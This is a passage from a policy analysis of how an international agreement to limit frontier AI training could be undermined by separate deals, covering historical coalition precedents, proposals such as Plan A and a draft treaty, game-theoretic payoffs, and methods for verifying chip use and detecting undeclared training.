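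European aviation shows how a bloc can take over negotiations after its members have made separate agreements. In 1992 the United States signed an "open skies" agreement with the Netherlands, which let airlines fly freely between the two countries. Passengers from neighbouring countries could now change planes in Amsterdam, so those countries risked losing traffic unless they signed their own agreements, and several did over the next few years. In 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled that eight members of the European Union (EU) had broken EU law in their aviation agreements with the United States. The EU then negotiated for all its members and signed a joint agreement in 2007, though their airlines still could not fly domestic routes in the United States.

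The EU also held together when Britain left. In 2017 the other 27 governments ruled out separate negotiations with Britain over its withdrawal, and they kept to this although British ministers visited many of their capitals. A separate deal would have been difficult anyway, because EU law gives the Union sole power over trade agreements and a court can rule against a member that breaks that law. Few coalitions have such a court. The Grand Alliance of 1701 also barred its members from negotiating separately, but it had no court to enforce the rule, and Britain broke it.

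A member can abuse the bloc rule by refusing to agree until its partners give it something in return. Turkey held up Sweden's entry into NATO for more than a year and a half. Within days of the Turkish parliament's approval in January 2024, the American government approved a $23 billion sale of fighter aircraft to Turkey. Lee reports Crawford's warning that a rival can also exploit NATO's unanimity rule, gaining a great deal by winning over a single member, even a very weak one.

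Majority voting removes the veto but lets an outsider break the coalition with a smaller total offer. If two of the three allies could accept a deal that binds all three, the outsider could offer them 10 each and the third nothing, for a total of 20. The EU can decide most trade matters by majority because its members have accepted a common legal order. States that distrust one another are unlikely to let the others vote away their security.

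Even without a joint negotiator, contracts between members could make a separate deal more expensive for the outsider. Joel Watson's *Contractual Chains* shows that parties who can contract only with their neighbours in a network can still come close to the best joint outcome. His solution combines penalties for cancelling with assurance contracts, which typically bind each party only if others also sign. In the three-ally example, A could owe its partners 12 for the harm done by its departure, and B could owe C 4. The outsider would then have to pay 30. However, someone would have to make A pay after it had joined the other side.

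### Disclosing contacts

Members can promise to tell one another about any approach from a rival. In October 1943 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to report enemy peace feelers to one another immediately and to consult on how to respond. The western allies told the Soviet government within days about the SS general's approach in Switzerland in March 1945, but this did not satisfy Stalin, whose officers could not attend the talks. Being told about a meeting may not reassure a partner that cannot find out what was discussed.

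The EU has used disclosure rules against separate energy deals. Russia signed agreements with several members for a gas pipeline called South Stream, and in 2013 the European Commission found that these broke EU law. Under rules from 2012, members had to submit energy agreements with outside governments, but usually only after signing them. Since 2017 they have had to submit oil and gas agreements before signing, while they can still change the terms. The rules do not cover commercial contracts, so a government can leave the deal to its companies. The Nord Stream 2 pipeline from Russia to Germany was arranged through such contracts.

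Disclosure gives the partners time to make a better offer or prepare a penalty, but does not by itself change what a member can gain by leaving. In most of the wartime cases, the partners had that time but could not use it well. News of a completed deal can even help the outsider, because it may lead others to leave. In the three-ally example, once B learns that A has left, the outsider needs to offer B only 4 instead of 10. The partners therefore benefit from hearing about an offer before A accepts it.

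A member can also exaggerate an offer to get more from its partners. Its partners will find this hard to disprove, because the rival has little reason to deny the story. A rival that wants to spread distrust can approach several members and expect them to report it. A duty to report contacts works best if partners treat reports as normal and do not punish the members that make them.

### Most-favoured-nation terms

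A most-favoured-nation clause entitles a party to the best terms that the other side gives anyone else. Members of the World Trade Organization must generally extend any tariff cut they give one member to all the others, though they may make exceptions for free-trade areas. In the three-ally example, such a clause would require an outsider paying A 10 to offer B and C 10 each as well. The cost of making sure the coalition breaks would rise from 14 to 30.

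Argentina's debt shows that a clause like this can influence a government's decisions. In 2005, after defaulting, Argentina offered its creditors new bonds worth much less than the old ones. It promised those who accepted that they could claim any better terms it voluntarily offered the others before the end of 2014. Some creditors refused the bonds and sued. In 2014 Argentina gave the clause as a reason for not paying them, and defaulted again. After the clause expired, a new government in 2016 paid many of the remaining creditors far more than those who had accepted the new bonds had received. The clause delayed the separate deals but did not prevent them, although Argentina also had political reasons for refusing to pay before 2016.

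A government can offer a concession to every country but word it so that only one is likely to benefit. Early in the twentieth century, Germany lowered its tariff on cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level that spent part of the summer at 800 metres or more. Every country with most-favoured-nation rights could claim the lower rate, but the wording plainly suited Swiss cattle. Offers of territory are often even harder to share. For example, only Egypt could recover Sinai.

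The clause does not stop a panic either. An offer of 1 to each of the three allies treats them equally, and each will accept if it expects the other two to leave. The promise to pay an ally more than 10 if it leaves alone, but only a token sum if all three leave, also treats them equally, and it costs the outsider almost nothing if they all leave.

Most-favoured-nation terms can even make it easier to settle first, because a party protected by them need not worry that it will regret settling early. In 1997 and early 1998, Mississippi, Florida and Texas reached separate settlements in their lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Their agreements entitled them to improvements if another state later got better terms, and they received more after Minnesota settled in May 1998.

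A hostile outsider also has no reason to sign such a clause. The allies can instead promise to share whatever any of them receives. If A had to split a payment equally with B and C, the outsider would need to pay 30 to leave A with 10. This works for money if B and C can make A hand over their shares.

### Matching the offer

Partners can also try to outbid the outsider. If the outsider offers A 13, B and C need to give A only 3 to make staying equally attractive. They would lose 12 together if A left, so they should be willing to match any offer up to 22. If the outsider paid A 22, C would then give up to 4 to keep B, and the outsider would have to pay B 8, again bringing the total to 30. But B and C may each wait for the other to pay, and an outsider that values the coalition's collapse at more than 30 can still outbid them.

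Crawford describes competition over an ally as a "bidding war" in which the ally compares what each side offers and whether it can believe each promise. The richest bidder does not always win. For example, the Arab offer to Egypt in 1978 failed.

A state can profit from both bidders, as Kyrgyzstan did in 2009. In February its president announced in Moscow that he would close an American air base, just as Russia promised about $2 billion in loans and aid. Russia paid part of the money. A few months later Kyrgyzstan let the Americans stay after they agreed to raise their annual rent from $17.4 million to $60 million. The American offer was far smaller than the Russian one, which suggests that the Kyrgyz government never much wanted to close the base.

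If a coalition matches every outside offer, all its members have a reason to seek one. Partners can reduce this problem by acting before a rival does. According to Lee, the CNA analysts recommend identifying where a rival could offer an ally something valuable that the United States could not. They also suggest deepening the alliance early, so that the ally would lose more by leaving later, and building institutional ties that could outlast a change of leader.

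## Who could leave a frontier AI training agreement, and through what deals

No agreement to limit frontier AI training exists yet, so we have to use proposals to work out who would probably join one and what separate deals those members could make. Some of those deals resemble things governments have already done.

### Who would join and who would decide

Any state could join the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025, but the United States and China would run it. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of a technical body. The Council acts only by consensus, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body can act alone to change the training thresholds, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The Council may invite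 other governments to join its discussions, but they cannot vote. The version published in July 2026 keeps the two-member Council.

The consensus rule protects each of the two powers from the other, but gives everyone else much less protection. The Council also approves challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that another party suspects. Read literally, the article on the Council would let either power block an inspection of itself or a friendly country, although both powers would still monitor with their own intelligence services.

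Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes it hard to sign a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear material through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A later government might find a declaration alone easier to withdraw than a treaty signature.

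The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released a proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries would first declare their compute, pause all new training runs, and then negotiate over what to allow.

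Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote a small part of the plan, describes what would follow. From the early 2030s, the United States and China would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as able as the most brilliant humans and use them to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Plan A allows continued progress, partly because its authors expect an agreement that achieves nothing for a long time to collapse.

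Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, proposes an agreement that starts with the United States and China and then brings in every state that has a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain (interview summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The other governments would follow the rules in return for a share of the benefits, but would have almost no vote. Each government would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator.

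*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* mainly criticizes Plan A for having no fixed procedure for settling disputes between governments. It quotes an episode from the plan's scenario in which a Chinese company finds a promising way, in 2031, for models to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until President Xi accepts a ban that also binds the United States. More generally, governments in the scenario ban whatever most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

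The critic objects that an agreement is supposed to narrow what its members can bargain over, and doubts that any tie-breaking rule would suit both powers. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than none, and invited better suggestions. He may be right, but the lack of a tie-breaking rule makes separate agreements more likely. A member that loses a dispute before a tribunal can at least tell its voters that it followed the rules, but if it loses an informal argument, it may threaten to leave next time.

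Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the people who wrote the plan individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. They also put the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent, equivalent to a constant risk of just over 6 per cent a year. These estimates come from people who support the plan, and there are no past cases to check them against.

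Some proposals would instead bring together middle powers, states with money and skilled researchers but no AI industry to match the American or Chinese one. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) calls them "bridge powers" and urges them to pool their computing capacity and researchers to build their own frontier models. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, but 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in other countries.

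A coalition of this kind would restrain nobody, and European chips used to train a frontier model could not also sit idle under a cap. Other advocates want middle powers to restrain themselves and press the United States and China to do the same. The obvious weakness is that the United States could pressure members one at a time, even if they had promised to share the losses from its retaliation. Supporters have suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave.

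### What governments had agreed by the end of 2026

None of the agreements and measures of autumn 2026 limits AI training. In September, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel that lets either government warn or question the other after something goes wrong. Their planned dialogue does not restrict what either country can train.

President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI on 20 November, after the meeting in Shenzhen. The agreement reached there on military decisions covers only how armed forces use AI systems and does not limit the size of training runs. The United States introduced new chip restrictions the same week. These may slow down companies that cannot buy the chips, but the United States accepted no limit on its own training. The Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) also has an AI initiative, but it sets no cap on training.

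These measures could still affect later bargaining. The dialogue gives the United States and China a forum for settling matters without their allies. The chip restrictions give the United States something valuable to offer, because it can lift them for one country at a time.

### A settlement between the two leading powers

If the United States and China decided between themselves to raise an existing agreement's cap, but only for facilities they both inspect, they would both get more capable models. Allies that had closed their own projects would fall further behind and become more dependent on the two countries.

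Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, such a settlement might not break the rules, since the Council can approve higher thresholds and the two powers are its only members. The allies would see the change once the two powers published it, but could not vote it down. If they had accepted this procedure when they joined, they would have little legal basis for calling the result a betrayal, though they might well consider it one.

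The two powers could also secretly agree to overlook each other's breaches. Medium-sized training runs need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These inspectors are meant to check each other, but the check fails if their governments have such an agreement. The technical body's staff would also see the code and data, but the Council appoints their director and can recall them. An ally would then have to rely on its own intelligence service to detect breaches.

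Britain and France agreed on most of what Britain wanted in October 1711, before the Dutch had seen the terms, and Russia and Austria divided Poland in January 1795 without consulting Prussia. Nothing similar has happened over AI. The September summit excluded America's allies but took nothing away from them. But a government that feared such a deal would have reason to hide some chips from the start, which could damage an agreement that both leading powers meant to keep.

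### Chips or model access in return for leaving

An outsider could offer a member chips, or the use of its best models, in exchange for dropping its limit on training or no longer pressing others to accept one. Coalitions of middle powers would be the most exposed to such offers, because the United States might stay outside them and has most of what their members lack. The member would get better AI than it could build alone. The outsider would spend very little, since letting one more government use an already trained model costs a company almost nothing.

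The outsider could also cut off access to the model later, so a cautious member might insist on chips, which it would keep. Partners would have a fair chance of noticing a large chip delivery from trade records and electricity use, but they might never notice an account on a foreign company's servers. They would probably notice when the member changed its policy, but by then it would have accepted the offer.

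The United States already ties access to AI to political alignment. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes a White House plan to export American hardware, models and standards "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) reports that 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity in June 2026 under Pax Silica, the American-led group for securing AI supply chains. A partnership text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also promises work on wider access to AI compute.

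In these deals, a country moves closer to the United States and expects chips and models in return. A deal to leave a training agreement could have similar terms, though none of these governments had a limit on training to give up. Once a country depends on American chips and models, the United States can threaten to stop supplying them without offering anything new.

### Hosting an outsider's training

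A member with cheap electricity and spare data centres could rent them to a company from a country outside the agreement. The company could then carry out a training run that would be difficult at home, and the host would get rent, investment and perhaps a share in the model. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require each party to stop anyone in its territory from training above the cap, so the host would breach the agreement even if it trained nothing itself.

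Partners could see the buildings and the power lines, but they would find it much harder to learn who was using the chips and for what. The host could describe the work as ordinary cloud computing. A host that wanted to leave openly could announce the contract, but it would have little reason to while the contract stayed secret.

Hosting is already a lawful business. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Gulf states are advertising their energy and capital to attract AI developers, although almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Press reports in 2025 described Chinese companies training models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia, where they could use American chips they could not buy at home.

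If a treaty forbade frontier AI training, a member might do its training abroad, and its partners might find out and still fail to act. Germany did something similar after the Treaty of Versailles banned it from having tanks and military aircraft. In the 1920s the German army secretly trained pilots at Lipetsk and tank crews near Kazan, both in the Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty. The Soviet army learned from the Germans in return. The *Manchester Guardian* exposed part of this cooperation in December 1926, but it continued until 1933, because Germany's former enemies did little about it.

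### An exemption for a national company

A government could make a separate deal with a company. It might let its leading AI developer exceed the cap in return for investment, jobs or early military use of the model. Companies in countries outside the agreement could also undercut those inside it, and the companies that lost business would lobby their governments for relief.

A government could most easily hide an exemption in the definitions of permitted AI. Scher and colleagues would allow AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars, and a friendly regulator could classify a much more general system as built for one of those uses. Partners could read a published exemption, but not a secret licence for military work. Under Plan A, where each government regulates its own companies, a favour to a company might look like an ordinary regulatory decision.

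In November 2023, during negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy similarly proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for the most general models. Two developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, stood to benefit. The attempt mostly failed, because the final law kept binding duties. The three governments made their proposal before there was any agreement to leave.

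A government can stretch an exemption a long way after signing an agreement, as Japan did with whaling. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling, but its founding treaty let each government issue permits for scientific research. Japan issued these permits for decades and the whale meat was sold, as its partners knew all along. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's Antarctic programme, and in 2019 Japan left the Commission and resumed commercial whaling openly.

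Companies also revise their unilateral promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It did not need any government's consent because it had not made the pledge to a government. The change would still have hurt a state that had relied on the pledge in setting its own policy.

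### Whether leaving would pay

All four deals depend on a member wanting more capable AI than the agreement allows. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a government that understands the danger would not want this if it trusted the others to hold back too.

They begin with the usual case for racing. It assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their survival. Katzke and Futerman reply that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous:

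- A rival that expected to lose might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. Secrecy would be hard to keep, and spies who got in could help the rival catch up.
- A system could gain a decisive advantage only by improving so quickly that no other military or AI system could keep pace. That would leave very little time to learn how to control it.
- The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's courts, legislature and voters.

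They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side likes joint restraint best but would rather race than hold back while the other races. Their example uses payoffs of 10 for joint restraint (C), 2 for advancing alone (T), 1 for a race (R) and 0 for being left behind (S).

If a government thinks its partner will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine, about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even far from perfect verification could be enough. They also think the agreement would need little enforcement, because nobody would want to break it.

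The 11 per cent depends heavily on the low value of T. If T were 9.9 instead of 2, a government would need to be 91 per cent confident in its partner, even though the gap between joint restraint and a race would be the same. Katzke and Futerman write that the confidence a government needs falls as that gap widens, but it depends on how much worse it is to win alone than to hold back together, compared with how much worse it is to be left behind than to race.

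They also give an example in which the United States fears superintelligence but builds it anyway. It is close to success and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead if it stops, which it considers just as disastrous as losing control. It therefore builds the system, purely for its own safety. Inspections that reduced the chance of China going ahead to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

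Others see a prisoner's dilemma, as in Gan's model of an AI pause. The model can also produce the trust dilemma and two other games, depending on what a government believes. The first row of the table uses Gan's assumptions (control is worth 4 times as much as survival, and the risk is 20 per cent if one side advances and 40 per cent if both do). Each of the other rows changes only the assumptions it lists.

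| What the government believes | C | T | R | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's assumptions | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Risk is 40% if one side advances, 50% if both do | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Trust dilemma |
| Risk is 60% if both advance | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Chicken |
| Full control is worth only as much as survival | 1.15 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Restraint is always better |
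| The same, but the side left behind does not survive | 1.15 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 | Trust dilemma |

In the game of chicken, each side wants to advance only if the other holds back. A government that advances first may therefore get away with it, because its partner would only hurt itself by following.

The last row comes closest to the government that Katzke and Futerman have in mind, which has little wish to dominate others but greatly fears being dominated. Their conclusion follows for that government, but not for one that values control of the technology highly and thinks the risk is low.

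The two governments may also hold different beliefs. If one is in the second row and the other in the first, the optimistic one will advance whatever happens, and the cautious one will advance too if it realises this. A training agreement could therefore fail because one capable government disagreed with the others about the danger, even if the others were right.

An outside offer can have the same effect as optimism. In the second row, a member that trusts its partner loses 0.3 by advancing alone. If an outsider adds 0.4 and the partner does not respond, advancing is worth 2.6 and restraint 2.5, which turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma for that member. With the payoffs Katzke and Futerman use, the outsider would have to add more than 8. The trust dilemma they describe therefore protects well against separate deals if governments believe that winning alone would be a disaster,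 but very little if they think it would be only slightly worse than holding back.

Treating a state as one person also overlooks how a leader's interests can differ from the country's. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a danger to the country that wins the race, but the leader who gained that power might see it as the main benefit of winning.

It is also uncertain whether the Chinese government believes it needs a deal. Plan A expects it to want one because it would otherwise fall behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that the Chinese government would see that gap as fatal, given China's lead in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. The plan's author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind generally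 does.

That may help the two sides reach an agreement, but it may also make the agreement harder to keep. If the side that is behind wants the deal most, a side that pulls ahead will want it less, and the lead could change several times before 2040. Leeds and Savun found the same danger in ordinary alliances, which were more likely to end early when a member became much stronger or weaker.

The critic also argues that a country might break Plan A to weaken its rival's economy rather than to build stronger AI. Under the plan, each of the two powers could destroy the other's compute, but it would lose its own too. If the Chinese economy depended less on AI chips than the American one, China might gain a relative advantage by destroying both. An American leader who thought of this would be reluctant to sign.

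### When more states can build frontier AI

In most of these arguments, the United States and China are the only countries whose restraint matters. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to, and one is that other countries' restraint may also come to matter.

Barnett looks for developments that would make the regime Scher and colleagues proposed unworkable. Some concern hardware, such as chips spreading too widely to trace. Others would make a cap on training compute less effective, or would involve a dangerous model that no one can prove has been deleted. The rest are political, including companies with too much influence, states that refuse inspection, and leaders who will not act against violators.

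At present, the United States and China could each plausibly bring their allies into an agreement. According to Barnett, this would become harder if AI development spread to more countries, because more governments would have to be satisfied, or if the world became more multipolar, with fewer states clearly on either side. A war between the two powers would be worse still, because it would rule out negotiation and give both a military reason to speed up AI development. Barnett considers such geopolitical changes difficult to reverse, unlike a state's refusal to allow inspections.

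How soon more countries could train frontier models depends heavily on algorithmic research. The familiar estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year, but Barnett cites an estimate as high as sixtyfold. If a training run needs 100,000 chips today, then at the sixtyfold rate it would need about 28 of the same chips in two years, not many more than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. That rate may well not last, but even the threefold rate would let many more governments and companies do such a run.

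Astral Codex Ten takes the opposite view, writing that countries other than the United States and China can't really do much with AI and that including them is mainly "a nice gesture". The United States and China together hold about 90 per cent of the world's compute, which supports this view. However, if the aim is to prevent even one dangerous training run, the absolute amount of compute a country has matters, not its share. If the world's compute doubled every year and the shares stayed the same, the other countries would have as much in three and a half years as the whole world has now.

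Some states may also prepare for an agreement by making it harder to enforce. Barnett warns that governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips, and that researchers might move to countries where nobody tracks their work. Diplomatic and economic pressure could probably deal with a few such countries, but not with many. New chips still come mostly from a small number of factories, so stockpiling would be easier to prevent than to fix afterward.

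An increase in the number of capable states would also create a problem for the two-member Council. Scher and colleagues allow it to expand, but each new member would have a veto. If every member were 90 per cent likely to support a needed change, and decided independently, two members would agree on it 81 per cent of the time and six members 53 per cent. Keeping other states out would avoid delays from the extra vetoes, but it would mean asking a country like India, or a group of European states, to give up a frontier model of their own under rules that the United States and China could change without them.

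## Verification and the time it leaves for a response

Each state that joins a limit on AI training will want to know that the others are keeping to it, and to find out in time to act if they are not.

### What inspectors would check

Most proposals start with the chips, because inspectors can count them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each government would submit a register of its chip clusters larger than 16 H100s. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so that a government could not report working chips as scrap and use them elsewhere.

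Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is easier because the supply chain depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, two or three companies dominate the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

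Inspectors have to find out what the chips inside a data centre are doing. Operators could keep running existing models for customers but could not train large new ones. They would declare their work, and inspectors would check the declarations by using cameras, measuring power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning some of the work. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

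For medium-sized training runs, a government would hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute before the run began. The code could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

An operator could also keep a log of everything its chips do. Inspectors would check the log to see whether the unexplained hours were enough for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. It requires very complete records. By the draft's figures, 10,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 1.2 days. That is about 1.3 per cent of a 90-day quarter, so inspectors would have to account for nearly 99 per cent of the chips' time to rule out a single run of that size.

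### Finding what nobody declared

Satellites can pick out data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s by their size, electrical equipment and heat. Each H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, so inspectors could also visit any site with an unusually large electricity supply. Scher and colleagues suggest checking aluminium smelters in case someone has converted one into a data centre.

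For smaller clusters, inspectors would depend more on sales records, interviews and informants. The register would probably start out incomplete. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. Even 100,000 H100s, used together, could reach the training limit in under three hours.

Inspectors would therefore look for the largest clusters first, aiming to be monitoring those above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about 12 days to reach the limit and one of 100 needs about 117, so this timetable leaves little room for delay. The timetable also allows two years to find the smallest clusters, which conflicts with the treaty text's requirement that governments register every covered cluster within 120 days.

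A secret project also needs people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough for the United States and China to interview many of them, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and confidentiality agreements could not stop anyone from reporting a violation. These measures would put a large project at real risk of exposure, but a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

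If evidence pointed to a particular site, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and until then other members could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. A country could refuse individual inspectors and any challenge inspections beyond 20 a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had a similar procedure since 1997, but no member has used it, so governments may hesitate to demand inspections.

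### What works now and what needs development

Scher and Thiergart concluded in November 2024 that governments could start physical inspections immediately, but that the vast majority of the other methods they surveyed needed years of research first. In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could probably do so within a few years if they made a serious effort.

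| Method | What it can show | Readiness, as judged in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Declared chips are still in place | Usable at once, with access to the site |
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared sites | Usable at once |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and forbidden research | Usable at once, but unpredictable |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips can run models but cannot efficiently train large ones | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
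| Rerunning declared work | The operator's log is accurate | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| A sealed device attached to each chip | What the chip has done | One version might take under two years to design and test |
| Chips that report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | Needs better protection against tampering |

Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that algorithms would improve quickly, that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. Verification could be ready sooner under easier conditions. Aaron Scher helped write this proposal and the other two, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

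Harack and colleagues also assumed that developers could spread one training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. This assumption makes verification harder, because inspectors would have to visit far more places and no single site would look large enough to arouse suspicion.

### How long a partner has to respond

Inspectors also have to find a breach early enough for a response. Gan estimates how much time they would have if a leading country and a follower six months behind agreed to pause development. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

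The follower is six months behind but takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from learning from the leader's past work, but it has less left to learn as the gap closes. In a simplified version, the gap is 100 units, and each month the follower closes 13 per cent of what remains by learning from the leader and a further 3.4 units through its own research. It starts at about 16 units a month and would close the gap in six months if it kept that pace. But the pace falls, so nearly a third of the gap is left after six months, and closing that takes about six more.

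Suppose monitoring detects a cheating country at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With Gan's payoffs, the deterrence condition requires this chance to be at least 32 per cent, which means

m ≥ 0.383/w.

If the window is 12 months, m must be at least 0.032, or about one finding every 31 months.

This would deter a calculating follower, because it would lose 1.5 if its partner caught it in time and gain only 0.7 if it succeeded. But a leader who overestimated the country's ability to hide a project, or cared less about the loss, might well try anyway, and the attempt would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

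Each country also has to be willing to bear the cost of monitoring. Gan sets the cost to each at 27 × m, a figure chosen for illustration. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At the start of the pause, the countries need an m of 0.032, which is below this limit, so the agreement can work.

The countries could not get much more certainty than that without losing more than they gain from cooperating. At 0.056 findings a month, a breach would still succeed about half the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month, and each country would lose 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperating.

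### Why the window shrinks

Compute keeps doubling every six months during Gan's pause. A follower that breaks out later starts with the same models but more chips, so it catches up faster. Inspectors still need a 32 per cent chance of finding the breach in time, but they have fewer months to find it.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
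|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Each country's payoff from a race is 1.0. When the window for a response falls to 6.89 months, at month 18.9, an agreement with enough monitoring to deter a breach is worth the same to each country as a race. Inspectors could still deter a breach after that, but both countries would prefer to race. A government that judged its safety by its visible lead would miss this danger, because the lead has not changed since the first day.

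Gan also calculates how this date moves when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
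| The follower's window to answer the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. In Gan's simulation, it reduces the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that reduction to the game lowers the assumed risk from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Countries then have less reason to break out and are willing to spend more on monitoring.

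The 31.8 months for cheaper monitoring marks when Gan's game stops applying, because the rest of the 36-month pause is too short for the follower to catch up. Unlike the other dates, it does not mark a failure of cooperation.

Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, longer than any of these dates. Members could gain time by tightening inspections every few months, restarting development earlier, or slowing the growth of compute. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, partly so that no member could build up a stock and then leave.

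A modest secret bribe from an outsider could also cut the life of an agreement by about half without changing anything that inspectors can see. If the outsider promises the follower something worth 0.2 for breaking the pause, the required chance of timely detection rises to 41 per cent, and on Gan's other assumptions the last month falls from 18.9 to about 9.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and nobody has measured how often inspectors would find a hidden AI project, so these dates do not forecast how long a real treaty would last. With the higher risks in the paper's own scenario, the leader's threat to respond becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

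The game also has only two countries, so it leaves out a third state that might catch up with both or pay one of them to leave. Its inspectors never raise false alarms, though a false alarm could end a pause that both sides were keeping.

Gan treats a country as having lost once its rival overtakes it. But in the simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months after a breach is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If all that matters is who gets there first, the follower gains much less from breaking out. If even a temporary lead is useful, for example in a military crisis, Gan's assumption is more reasonable.

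Even when monitoring is good enough, a race remains an equilibrium. If each country expects the other to cheat, each does best by cheating too, and they both get 1.0 minus what they spent on the inspectors. Gan therefore shows that cooperation can hold, but not that governments would achieve it.

### Monitoring compared with limits built into chips

Governments could also build the limit into the chips. Aarne and Petrie discuss a design in which an extra processor in a sealed enclosure could either report what the chip has done or block forbidden work.

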